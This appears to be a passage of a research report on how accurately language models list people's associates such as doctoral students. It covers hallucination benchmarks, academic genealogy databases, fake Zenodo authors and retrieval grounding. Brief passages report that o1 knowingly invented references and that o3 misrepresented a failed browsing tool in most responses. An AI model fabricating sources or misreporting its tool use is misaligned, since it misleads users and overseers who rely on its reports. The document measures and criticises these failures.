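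A rate also depends on what people ask. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o checked about 100,000 replies from the o1 series for deception and flagged 0.04% as "intentional hallucinations", in which the model's written reasoning suggested that it was aware of making something up. Most of these came from requests for references that the model could not look up. In one, the model cited a 2018 paper on X-ray optics by "Souza, D. A. & Santos, R. F.", which OpenAI could not find in a quick search. Because the 0.04% covers replies to all kinds of prompts, it is a poor guide to how often requests for references produce made-up authors.

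### PersonQA

PersonQA, OpenAI's own test of facts about people, is a set of questions paired with publicly available facts. OpenAI reports an accuracy figure and a hallucination rate for each model. It describes the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but both figures must be shares of all the questions, because they add up to well under 100% for most models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming that every reply was right, wrong or a refusal.

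| Model | Date of results | Correct | Wrong | Answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | 50% | 30% | 80% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | December 2024 | 28% | 52% | 80% | 65% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 75% | 27% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 22% | 15% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 97% | 20% |
| o1, retested | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
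| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini, retested | August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 72% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 30% | 49% | 79% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 16% | 53% | 69% | 77% |

The results in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) attracted the most attention. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for its successor o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI expected the o4-mini result because smaller models know less about the world. It said that o3's rate was higher than o1's because o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and it called for more research into the cause.

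The table partly supports that explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. Its error rate doubled as a share of all questions but rose only from 25% to 36% as a share of answers. Some of the increase therefore came from answering more often, though o3 was also less reliable when it did answer. With a penalty of one point per error, o1 would score 31 out of 100 and o3 would score 26. Willison (2025), a software developer and widely read blogger, doubted that the change was interesting enough to justify dozens of headlines.

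OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) shows why hallucination rates should be read alongside accuracy. GPT-4.5's hallucination rate of 19% was almost the same as the 20% then reported for o1, but GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly and o1 only 55%. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest and most knowledgeable model at the time, and it evidently did well by knowing more, since it rarely declined to answer. By contrast, o3-mini had the lowest hallucination rate in the table in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), 14.8%, because it left nearly two-thirds of the questions unanswered. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-4o.

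Some published comparisons are unreliable. The GPT-4.5 card gives GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 52% and an accuracy of 28%, the same figures OpenAI had published for GPT-4o-mini two months earlier. This looks like a labeling mistake, and it makes GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o seem much larger than a fall in hallucination rate from 30% to 19%. Scores also changed on retesting. The hallucination rate of o4-mini dropped by 12 points between April and August 2025, while its accuracy stayed the same. OpenAI updates its models after launch and warns that later results may differ, but this drop is nearly as large as the gap between o1 and o3.

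Outsiders can't check how many of the test's questions are about associates. As far as Willison could tell in April 2025, OpenAI had shared no further details about it. A model's score might therefore depend much more on questions about birthplaces and job titles than on those about advisers or spouses.

PersonQA no longer seems to be in use. The latest results appear to be in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025), which covers two open models. OpenAI ran the test without web browsing. The GPT-5 card from the same month uses other tests of factual accuracy, as do the company's cards from August and September 2026.

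### How FActScore checks a biography

One of the tests in the GPT-5 card is FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. It breaks each biography into separate claims and checks them one at a time. Take the sentence "Professor R, who took her doctorate at Leeds under Professor M, supervised A and D." It contains four claims:

1. R took her doctorate at Leeds.
2. M supervised R's doctorate.
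3. R supervised A.
4. R supervised D.

If D does not exist but the other three claims are true, the sentence scores 75%. Marking the whole sentence right or wrong would hide either the false claim or the three true ones.

OpenAI checked the claims with its o3 model and the web instead of Wikipedia. One copy of o3 listed all the factual claims in a reply that were relevant to the question. OpenAI then split these claims into batches of ten and gave each batch to another copy of o3, along with the question and the full reply. That copy searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

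By this method, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. The comparison covers FActScore and LongFact. LongFact's questions are about people, places, other specific things and broad concepts, so the result isn't only about biographies.

Automatic graders also make mistakes. OpenAI had people check a similar grader, which it used on replies to ordinary ChatGPT prompts, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. This is reassuring about missed errors, but disagreement on 25% of claims is large when a model's measured error rate may be only a few percent.

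Claims about students are probably harder to check than most. If Wikipedia doesn't mention that R supervised A, a checker that relies on it will find no support for a true claim. A web search might turn up A's thesis or leave the claim "unsure". The score also gives every claim the same weight, so a biography can offset an invented student with easy statements, such as that R is a scientist and works at a university. Leaving out her students doesn't lower the score. Checking each claim separately can also miss a biography that mixes up two people, as Chiang and Lee's example of the two Hanleys showed.

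### A researcher marks his own biographies

People can avoid many of these problems by checking biographies of themselves. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in each reply. He collected the replies between April 2025 and February 2026 through the developers' programming interfaces, not their chat websites.

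Of the 33 replies in Monperrus's results table, 13 show no errors, including those from GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other 20 contain at least 96 false statements in total. So 61% of the biographies contain errors, but the error rate per claim is unknown because Monperrus did not count the true statements.

| Model | False statements |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
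| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1, o4-mini | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 or more |

Grok 4 named Mireille Ducassé as Monperrus's doctoral supervisor, when the supervisor was Jean-Marc Jézéquel. Ducassé is a computer scientist in Rennes, where Monperrus took his doctorate, so the error fits the pattern in which a model names the wrong real person from the right place and field. DeepSeek V3.1 made a related error by crediting Monperrus with RepairThemAll, a tool that his former students built without him. Other models got the year, university or subject of his doctorate wrong, invented research groups or credited him with awards he had not won.

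This is the only wrong supervisor that Monperrus lists, but he does not report how many of the biographies mentioned a supervisor at all, so we cannot conclude that models get supervisors right 32 times out of 33. To measure that error rate, he would have had to ask the models directly who the supervisor was.

Length is a bigger problem for the comparison between models. The longest reply came from gpt-oss-20b, which ranked last, and was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which tied for first. Suppose two models are equally reliable, each getting 10% of its claims wrong, but one makes 5 claims and the other makes 40. The first averages half an error and has a 59% chance of making none, while the second averages four errors and has about a 1% chance of making none.

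The error count therefore favors models that leave things out. One version of Qwen3 replied that no widely recognized figure was called Martin Monperrus. Monperrus accepts this as true but regards the lack of a biography as a different kind of failure, and the model does not appear in his table. GPT-5 recommended checking other sources for accurate and current information, which he considers good practice. It would be fairer to also count the true facts in each reply, or to ask every model for a biography with the same number of claims.

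One biography per model is also too few to rank the models. GPT-4o-mini made no errors and GPT-4o made two, but on PersonQA GPT-4o-mini was wrong far more often than GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash made none, and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro made four. Monperrus reasonably concludes from GPT-5.1's two errors that the leading developers have not permanently solved the problem. But his abstract lists the "gpt-5 family" among the models that did not hallucinate at all, which GPT-5.1's errors contradict.

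Monperrus argues that he represents average people because he is not widely known. But he has left much more text online than most people, including papers, software and university pages. He also has no known namesakes, so the test leaves out errors from confusing two people. A recent doctoral graduate with a common name would be a much harder subject.

Monperrus also tried to automate the marking. He gave five models a list of all the false statements he had found and asked which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of them, and 99% of the statements it flagged were real matches. GPT-4o-mini found 34%, and only a quarter of its flags were right. But a model working from such a list can't detect errors that aren't on it, so using this method for another person would still require someone to mark that person's biographies by hand first.

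### Closed-book results in late 2026

The most recent closed-book results concern facts in general. They come from a benchmark that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) and still maintains. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Some answers may be people's names, but the benchmark has no separate category for facts about people.

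It has three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so a refusal costs nothing. The hallucination rate is

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

This formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. PersonQA's rate has the same name but is a share of all questions. GPT-4.5's 19% on PersonQA would be about 86% by this formula, because out of every 100 questions it failed to answer 22 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 19 of those.

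Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026, drops questions that most models had come to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on it, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. The difference between these figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and the remaining 9% only partly or not at all. By the benchmark's formula, its hallucination rate is then about 12/21, or 57%, which means that it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

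Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, though it is too small to know very much. A low hallucination rate is good evidence that a model will abstain when it should, but a user who wants names also needs to know how often the model can supply them.

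Both the best accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate have improved quickly. In Artificial Analysis's results for an earlier edition of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In September 2026, before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

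Newer models do not always guess less. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions and gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. OpenAI also saw both correct and wrong answers increase from o1 to o3. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. If all the other answers were wrong, its error rate was 27%. The same model answered about 70% of questions correctly on two other tests, one of them AA-Omniscience, so a model's error rate also depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

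OpenAI's recent system cards focus on ChatGPT conversations. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's August update, reports errors per claim and per reply for three sets of prompts: typical fact-heavy prompts, prompts that had led users to report errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only conversations in which users had reported errors, and measures the share of replies with any error. Astra's rate was substantially lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI chose these prompts because earlier models had failed on them, and it cautions that the error rates are much higher than in everyday use.

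None of these figures can be used as an error rate for questions about someone's associates. If Claude Fable 5.2 is wrong on 12% of AA-Omniscience questions, it would probably do worse at listing all of Professor R's students, because few texts record them. The newest results here on facts about people are the last few rows of MonperrusBench, from January and February 2026. They cover three models' answers about one man. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors, the small open model Molmo 2 made five, and Kimi K2 made eight.

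## What curated records of students and collaborators contain and omit

A curated record may list Professor R's students even if a model cannot recall them. Some records link supervisors to the people they trained, others link people who wrote papers together, and a laboratory's alumni page may list everyone who ever worked there. Using the wrong kind of record can replace an invented student with a real coauthor who was not R's student.

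### Genealogies of doctorates

The Mathematics Genealogy Project aims to list everyone with a doctorate in mathematics, which it takes to include statistics, computer science and operations research (*Mission Statement*). Each entry should give the person's name, university, year, dissertation title and advisers. The database had 321,553 records in March 2025 (*Search the database*). Most of the data comes from universities and from Dissertation Abstracts, an index of theses. Staff process every submission by hand (*Submit Data*), and in January 2025 the backlog was more than two months (*News*). Some older entries may lack a third adviser, because the database could not properly record more than two until 2009.

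The American Astronomical Society hosts a similar database, the Astronomy Genealogy Project (AstroGen), which takes more care to identify who supervised each thesis. In the Netherlands and Germany, the official supervisor long had to be a full professor, even if a junior colleague directed the research. According to AstroGen's *FAQs*, its team reads the acknowledgements in the roughly two-thirds of theses that are online and tries to list the people who actually supervised the work, often alongside the official supervisor. A separate "mentor" field lists others who played a major role. AstroGen includes 47,550 people with astronomy-related doctorates, and its editors name the countries for which they consider it "nearly complete".

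Academic Tree (in full, the Academic Family Tree) is a nonprofit database of all academic fields, to which users add people and links directly. It grew out of a genealogy of neuroscience that David and Hayden describe in *Neurotree* (2012). They list five types of link: research assistant, graduate student, postdoctoral fellow, research scientist and collaborator. "Graduate student" includes people who wrote only a master's thesis, so such a link does not establish that the mentor supervised a doctorate. Ke, Liang and colleagues extracted 743,176 links from Academic Tree for *A dataset of mentorship in bioscience with semantic and demographic estimations* (2022). Of these, 85% were for graduate students and 9% for postdocs.

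Academic Tree probably omits most postdocs. *Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships* used its data on training that ended between 2000 and 2020, in a sample of 365,446 students but only 23,721 postdocs. Yet Miura, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Disciplinal, Large Scale Mentorship Dataset and Demographics*, cite figures for four broad areas that had nearly as many postdocs as graduate students from the same cohort. Postdocs are probably missing because many of Academic Tree's links come from ProQuest, a commercial database of dissertations, which postdocs do not write. ProQuest also does not distinguish people with the same name, according to Ke and colleagues, so some students could be listed under another person with their supervisor's name.

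### Wikidata's relations

Wikidata, which volunteers edit, can record the relation between a professor and a student using the properties "doctoral advisor", "doctoral student", "student" and "student of". CityGraph, a university wiki, reproduces the definition of "doctoral student" on its page *doctoral student (P185)*.

| Property | Whose entry contains it | What it asserts about R and A |
|---|---|---|
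| Doctoral advisor | A's | R supervised A's doctorate |
| Doctoral student | R's | R supervised A's doctorate |
| Student of | A's | R taught A |
| Student | R's | R taught A |

A search for a researcher's doctoral students under "student" can also return other students, while a search under "doctoral advisor" alone misses those whom an editor recorded under the broader property. If an editor enters "student" instead of "student of" on a student's page, the record lists the student as the researcher's teacher.

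Editors also enter a researcher's students and each student's adviser separately. R's own page might list two students while six other pages list her as doctoral adviser, so a program should also search for everyone whose adviser is R.

The broader properties cover relationships that have little in common with modern supervision. A medieval master might examine a candidate for a license to teach, and a teacher in the Islamic tradition might license a student to pass on one particular text. *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* merges "doctoral advisor", "student" and "student of" because each is too sparse on its own for earlier centuries. The paper predicts that "doctoral advisor" alone would lead back only to about the nineteenth century. There is less reason to merge the properties for living professors.

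### Why a coauthor may not be a student

The nonprofit OurResearch launched OpenAlex in 2022, according to the University of California. The database combines publication data from several sources and uses an algorithm to decide which papers under the same name belong to the same author. The German research center Schloss Dagstuhl maintains DBLP, a computer science bibliography. In either database, a link between two people means only that both names appear on a paper.

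ORCID gives researchers a personal identifier and a page where they can list their publications and jobs. OpenAIRE, a European research database, uses the job entries to link people to institutions, with dates where available. Two such entries can show that R and B worked at the same university in the same years, which makes them colleagues at most.

The people who maintain a laboratory's alumni page usually know its former members, but they may list postdocs, visitors and technicians together with doctoral students. Some groups record roles more precisely, as in Murray Wiki's *Property:Co-advisor*, from a Caltech research group's site, which stores "co-advisor" as a named relation that a program can read.

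Coauthorship is unreliable evidence of supervision. B wrote papers with Professor R without studying under her, and another person might finish a doctorate under R without ever publishing with her. Ke and colleagues searched a large publication index for papers coauthored by mentors and trainees listed in Academic Tree, and found at least one for only 46% of the people listed. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss papers outside the index and some variant spellings. But Academic Tree also covers fields such as literature, where joint papers are less common.

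The gap between Google Scholar and OpenAlex in *Remembering Unequally*, 14.73 coauthors per researcher against 171.64, shows how much a coauthor list depends on the database. The mean Jaccard similarity between the two lists was 0.08. For lists X and Y, this is

|X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

the number of people on both lists divided by the number on either. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nobody in common score 0.

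The score of 0.08 could mostly reflect the difference in length between the lists rather than contradictions between the databases. If Google Scholar lists 15 people and OpenAlex lists the same 15 and 157 more, the similarity is 15/172, or about 0.09. Because 15 and 172 are average lengths, the lists for some researchers may still conflict. Much of the gap may exist because researchers confirm only some of their coauthors on Google Scholar, whereas OpenAlex counts everyone on a joint paper. If so, a person's absence from a researcher's Google Scholar list is very weak evidence that the two never wrote together.

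### Gaps and mistakes

Wikidata has a notability requirement, so it omits many people who hold doctorates. *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* describes its coverage as skewed toward scholarship in English, German and French, recent centuries and people at universities. Academic Tree's records are much sparser before 2000, so *The academic Great Gatsby Curve*, a study of mentors and their trainees, starts in that year. The number of people listed also varies by field. The version of Academic Tree that Ke and colleagues used has 135,756 neuroscientists and 23,497 economists.

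Miura and colleagues compared 10,000 people in Academic Tree with researchers in OpenAlex and found that Academic Tree overrepresents American and British institutions and renowned researchers. They report that its members exceed the average 230-fold in impact and 32,000-fold in productivity, which is too much to be credible, though the direction is plausible. Tol (2023), in *The Nobel Family*, found that Academic Tree already had most of the academic ancestry of Nobel laureates. Models also recognize prominent people best, so Wikidata and Academic Tree may help least with the people models recognize worst. A genealogy compiled by going through a university's theses can do better because it will include graduates who never became known.

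There is less evidence about errors than about gaps. *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* had no independently verified sample for estimating how many links are wrong. Its one consistency check, on about 470,000 Wikidata statements, found 369 pairs of people listed as each other's teachers. The researchers removed these circular links without examining them individually, noting that two colleagues may really have taught each other. Even if all 738 statements were wrong, they would make up only 0.16% of the total. The check cannot detect a student listed under the wrong professor, so this figure is not an overall error rate.

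Academic Tree does not require documentation for new links. Visitors can report errors, which volunteer editors check, usually against public information on the web. Tol notes that some contributors have given the tree "mythical depth" by tracing the ancestry of the medieval philosopher William of Ockham to Jesus Christ.

Two records may also agree because they have the same origin. *Academic ancestor graphs from Wikidata*, a blog post by a Wikidata contributor, explains that Wikidata imported the Mathematics Genealogy Project's data. If the project listed the wrong adviser for someone, Wikidata could well repeat the mistake, and their agreement would not be evidence that the adviser was correct.

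### False authors on Zenodo and ResearchGate

The errors described so far could all be honest mistakes. Brzozowski and Chung also found a large batch of records that look deliberately false, on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* notes that anyone with a free account can create a DOI there. Brzozowski and Chung searched for two journal titles that had appeared beside models' stock names, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Six of the 1,661 results were legitimate papers from a journal with a similar name, and Brzozowski and Chung classify the other 1,655 as the work of invented authors.

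They found neither journal in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and describe both as nonexistent. Websites do publish PDFs under the two titles, but one ISSN (a journal's standard number) used on those sites belongs to a legitimate Chinese journal. None of the 1,655 records links to a publisher's version of the paper.

The publication dates on these records are also suspect. They range from 2020 to 2023, but Zenodo lets uploaders enter any date. DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, timestamps each registration on its own server, and users cannot change that timestamp. For 99% of the records, it falls in March or April 2026.

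A gap between the two dates does not prove deceit by itself, since a researcher who uploads an old article creates the same gap. But a genuine article would normally have a publisher's DOI and a traceable journal. The pace of the uploads also suggests automation. It rose from one or two a month to 991 in March and 666 in April. (These figures add up to slightly more than 1,655, so at least one count must be a little off.)

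Brzozowski and Chung report that the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although they had not searched for that name. Liam Chen had 74, and eight Italian-sounding names appeared on exactly 17 papers each. The other frequent names were not among the stock names from their experiments with models, and Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that some stock names may belong to real researchers. The evidence against the journals and dates is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular author does not exist.

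On ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers post their work, Brzozowski and Chung collected 436 publication entries with stock names. One profile with a verified university email address lists 35 papers and no citations. The papers cover subjects from computer security to oil refining and medical imaging. At least three list Elena Vasquez as a coauthor, and one of these also lists Aris Thorne, the name Gemini generates most often. The verified address shows that someone had access to a university account, but it doesn't show that the coauthors exist.

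Such entries became much more common in late 2025. Stock surnames appeared together on 62 ResearchGate pages in April 2026, while a comparison group of ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month.

### Which records the false names could reach

Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 Zenodo records by May 2026, though it did include two other papers by "Elara Voss". OpenAlex may be more likely to include the Zenodo records. According to its *xpac*, it added more than 190 million works in November 2025, including everything in DataCite. It leaves these works out of search results by default because their data is generally of lower quality, but users can include them by changing one setting. If OpenAlex has continued to import new DataCite records, a program that uses this setting could retrieve Elena Vasquez as a coauthor.

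Doctoral genealogies are safer than coauthorship records, partly because a fake paper creates a false coauthorship but no thesis or adviser. Staff at the Mathematics Genealogy Project also process submissions by hand and might catch a false student, although they may not compare every claim with a thesis. AstroGen's team collects most of its data itself, from online theses and university libraries. Academic Tree and Wikidata let users add links directly and rely on others to notice mistakes, so an invented student could stay there for a long time.

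### What a record needs to correct a list of names

A record can correct a list of Professor R's students only if it is about the same Professor R, and her name may not be enough to establish this. AstroGen's editors point out that the name "Y. Zhang" has appeared on more than ten scientific papers a day for many years, and nobody is likely to know how many people share it. A stable identifier such as an ORCID number solves the problem where one exists, but Miura and colleagues could use ORCID to match only 6,766 of Academic Tree's 876,304 people to OpenAlex. In RePEc Genealogy, a database of economists, students must register for an identifier before anyone can add them, according to its *FAQ*. This prevents confusion between namesakes but omits students who never register.

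Identifiers also have to stay the same. Iremonger (2025) reported in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in authors* that after OpenAlex rebuilt its database in November 2025, only 30% of the author identifiers attached to papers matched the separate table of authors, down from 98.9%. OpenAlex may have fixed this since.

A record must also state the relation between two people. If A was R's doctoral student and B was not, a list of R's doctoral students would include A and exclude B, but a list of R's coauthors might include both. Dates help separate people with the same name and expose impossible claims, such as a student who graduated before R began supervising. The date of the last update matters because a recent graduate may not have been added yet. If each link has a source, such as a thesis's acknowledgements, readers can check the claim and see whether two records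 depend on the same evidence.

A statement of whether the list is complete determines how much a missing name means. Suppose that a name from the chatbot has probability p of belonging to one of R's students, and that the record contains a share c of her students, with random omissions and no false entries. If the name is not in the record, the probability that it is nevertheless correct is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

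If a person has a 50% chance of being a researcher's student before a user checks a record, the person's absence from the record lowers that chance to 33% when it contains half of the researcher's students, 9% when it contains nine-tenths, and zero when it is complete. AstroGen lists the countries for which its coverage is nearly complete, which gives a user some basis for estimating what share of students it contains. An alumni page headed "Former members" gives almost no basis for an estimate, so a user should look for another source before deleting a name that the page lacks.

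## How supplying a record changes the answer

Suppose a genealogy lists four of Professor R's six doctoral students: A, whom the chatbot had already named, and F, G and H, whom it had missed. With that entry in its context, the chatbot only has to read the names correctly instead of recalling them, provided the entry is about the right Professor R and the right relation.

### The steps of grounding

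Grounding an answer about someone's associates takes six steps:

1. Identify the person. Use her university, field and dates to turn the name into a stable identifier, such as an ORCID number or a Wikidata entry.
2. Choose the relation. "Who worked with R?" could be a question about coauthors, colleagues or students, and each needs a different record.
3. Fetch the record. Keep its date and any statement of how complete it is, along with the names.
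4. Place it in the context. State the relation beside each name ("A, doctoral student of R, graduated 2009"), so that the model doesn't have to infer it from a heading.
5. Answer only from the record. Tell the model to give the names listed under the chosen relation, and to say so if there are none.
6. Cite the entry for each name. One link at the end of a list of six names doesn't show which of them it supports.

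A person or an ordinary program can do the first four steps, which leaves the model few chances to make a mistake. A chatbot with web search does all six itself. A mistake in the first step is the hardest to notice, because the model can then copy the wrong person's students accurately and cite the page they came from.

### Professor R with four names on record

If the chatbot names A, F, G and H and nobody else, its precision is 4/4 and its recall is 4/6. F1 rises from 0.18 to 0.80.

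One might let the model fill the gap with names from memory. Here it would add B, C, D and E, all of them wrong, so precision would fall to 4/8 and recall would stay at 4/6. There is a simple rule for when an extra name helps. If c of the g names given are correct and there are t true names, then

F1 = 2c / (g + t).

Adding a name that has probability q of being correct raises the expected F1 only if q is greater than c / (g + t), which is half the current F1. A name from memory would need a better than 40% chance (4/10) of being right to improve the four-name list, compared with only 9% (1/11) for the original five-name list. Guesses are therefore less worth adding when the record is better. Names from memory can still be useful leads if the chatbot lists them separately as unconfirmed.

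### GPT-5 with and without browsing

OpenAI tested several models on FActScore biographies with and without web browsing. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong in each condition, as printed in OpenAI's charts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Without browsing | With browsing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |
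| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 73% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 86% |

Browsing removed about three-quarters or more of every model's errors. The choice of model also mattered, since gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors from memory than o3 did with the web. OpenAI's charts show gpt-5-main (6.9%) and GPT-4o (5.6%) only without browsing. Oddly, GPT-4o did much better than o3. It may have made safer claims, but the charts don't give the number of claims or their difficulty.

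Browsing made less difference on LongFact, the other test in the charts. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking's error rate fell from 1.1% to 0.7% on broad concepts and from 1.4% to 0.8% on specific people, places and things. One would expect this if models remember general knowledge better than the details of people's lives.

These rates cover claims of every kind, including birthplaces, jobs and prizes, and are not broken out for associates. FActScore's notable subjects also have many web pages about them, and the grader could have consulted the same pages as the model it was grading. If a popular page names the wrong doctoral adviser, the model might repeat the error and the grader might mark it correct.

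### Biographies and lists from curated sources

In *ADAM*, Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2025) tested a curated source instead of the open web. They compiled records of about four million people, matched them to Wikidata identifiers, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,650 of those people. Their program first looks for an exact match to the name. If the match is ambiguous, it collects similar names across languages, then removes candidates with the wrong nationality or a birth date more than 20 years off. It then picks the remaining candidate whose biography best fits the question.

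Without a record, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from about 65% for the least-viewed people to over 90% for the most-viewed. With a record, most scores for GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were above 95%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B rose from below 40% to well above 70% for people of medium and high popularity. Records narrowed but did not close the gap in accuracy between obscure and famous people. They helped most with simple recall questions, such as who someone's students were.

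The test somewhat overstates how much retrieval helps. The question writer worked from Wikipedia summaries, and the records contain similar biographical text, so the record probably often contained the answer. Each record had to include a biography, nationality, birth date and birthplace, but not a list of associates. The 20-year filter would also do little to distinguish two living professors with the same name and nationality.

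*AIstorian lets AI be a historian* (2025) describes a system that writes biographies using facts from a knowledge graph, which is a database of people and things connected by named relations. Its hallucination rate was 47.6% lower than that of the best earlier methods. The system also has several model "agents" that look for errors, and the paper reports that they lowered the hallucination rate too, so the reduction isn't due to the graph alone. The system's graph retrieval had 50% higher precision and 21% higher recall than the best earlier retrieval method. These figures compare it with other systems, some of which also used retrieval, so they don't show how much a record improves on a closed-book answer.

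Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's test is still the closest to asking a model for a list of students. Models did far better when given the relevant Wikipedia page than when answering from memory. But the researchers chose the page, so the models skipped the first three steps.

When the model has to search for itself, the benefit can be much smaller. Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that web search hardly changed the share of real physicists among the people two Gemini models recommended, and that the lists usually varied more from one request to the next with search on. Search did make Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often when asked for people similar to someone who was not a physicist or did not exist, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse more often.

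### Web search, a database query or a prepared profile

None of these experiments used the same questions about associates to compare ways of supplying a source, but the methods differ in how much they leave to the model.

With web search, the model writes the queries, selects which results to open and interprets them. Only this method can find a student who appears in a single thesis or obituary, but it is also the least predictable, and sometimes the search doesn't happen. For *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in Dublin, Warsaw, Amsterdam, Vilnius and Tallinn. The first 600 requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through an interface that did not support search for that model, so the replies came from memory and Żatuchin had to collect them again. Of the 2,400 replies in the final data, 177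 had no citation. Nearly all of the uncited OpenAI replies were questions back to the user, which leaves about 40 answers with no source.

A failed search is more dangerous if the model doesn't report it. In one OpenAI test with a broken browsing tool, 61% of o3's responses misrepresented what had happened, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. Software can guard against this by checking that a page was retrieved before showing the user an answer about it.

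A database query leaves less room for error. Once a program has Professor R's identifier, it can request a list of everyone whose doctoral adviser is R, with a link to each entry. The query specifies the relation, so it won't return someone who was only a coauthor unless the database is wrong. But an empty result can mean either that R had no students or that nobody has entered them. If a model writes the query, it may also choose the wrong property.

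A prepared profile is a short text that someone has already checked, such as a page listing R's students with years, roles and sources. Given one, the model doesn't need to search or choose between people. A profile suits a department or archive that often gets the same questions, but it takes work to write and needs updating when another student graduates.

Some evidence supports keeping such a profile short. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. For Pythia, a family of older open models, they also inserted true statements about other countries' capitals before the question. The more of these they added, the less often the models used the false statement. By analogy, a page listing the students of every professor in R's department could be a worse source than an extract about R alone.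 Current commercial models handle long texts far better than Pythia, so the effect may be small for them.

### The wrong namesake

Some of the pages that Żatuchin's models cited for Warsaw were about businesses in Warsaw, Indiana. The models also cited pages about Dublin, Ohio, for Dublin and pages about Amsterdam, New York, for Amsterdam. Of the 2,400 replies, 182 (7.6%) cited at least one local American business. These businesses made up 4.7% of the citations for Warsaw, 1.9% for Dublin and 1.4% for Amsterdam, but only 0.2% for Vilnius and 0.1% for Tallinn, which have no American namesake. The pages existed, so a check that only tested the links would have missed the error.

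People's names cause the same trouble as these namesakes of places. In *Beyond coauthorship*, Choi (2026) compiled a coauthor network for transportation research. Two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, judged whether the records in each of 372 difficult pairs belonged to the same author. Each pair shared a surname, a first initial and at least two coauthors. The models received the full names, journals, sample paper titles and shared coauthors, and answered "same", "different" or "unsure".

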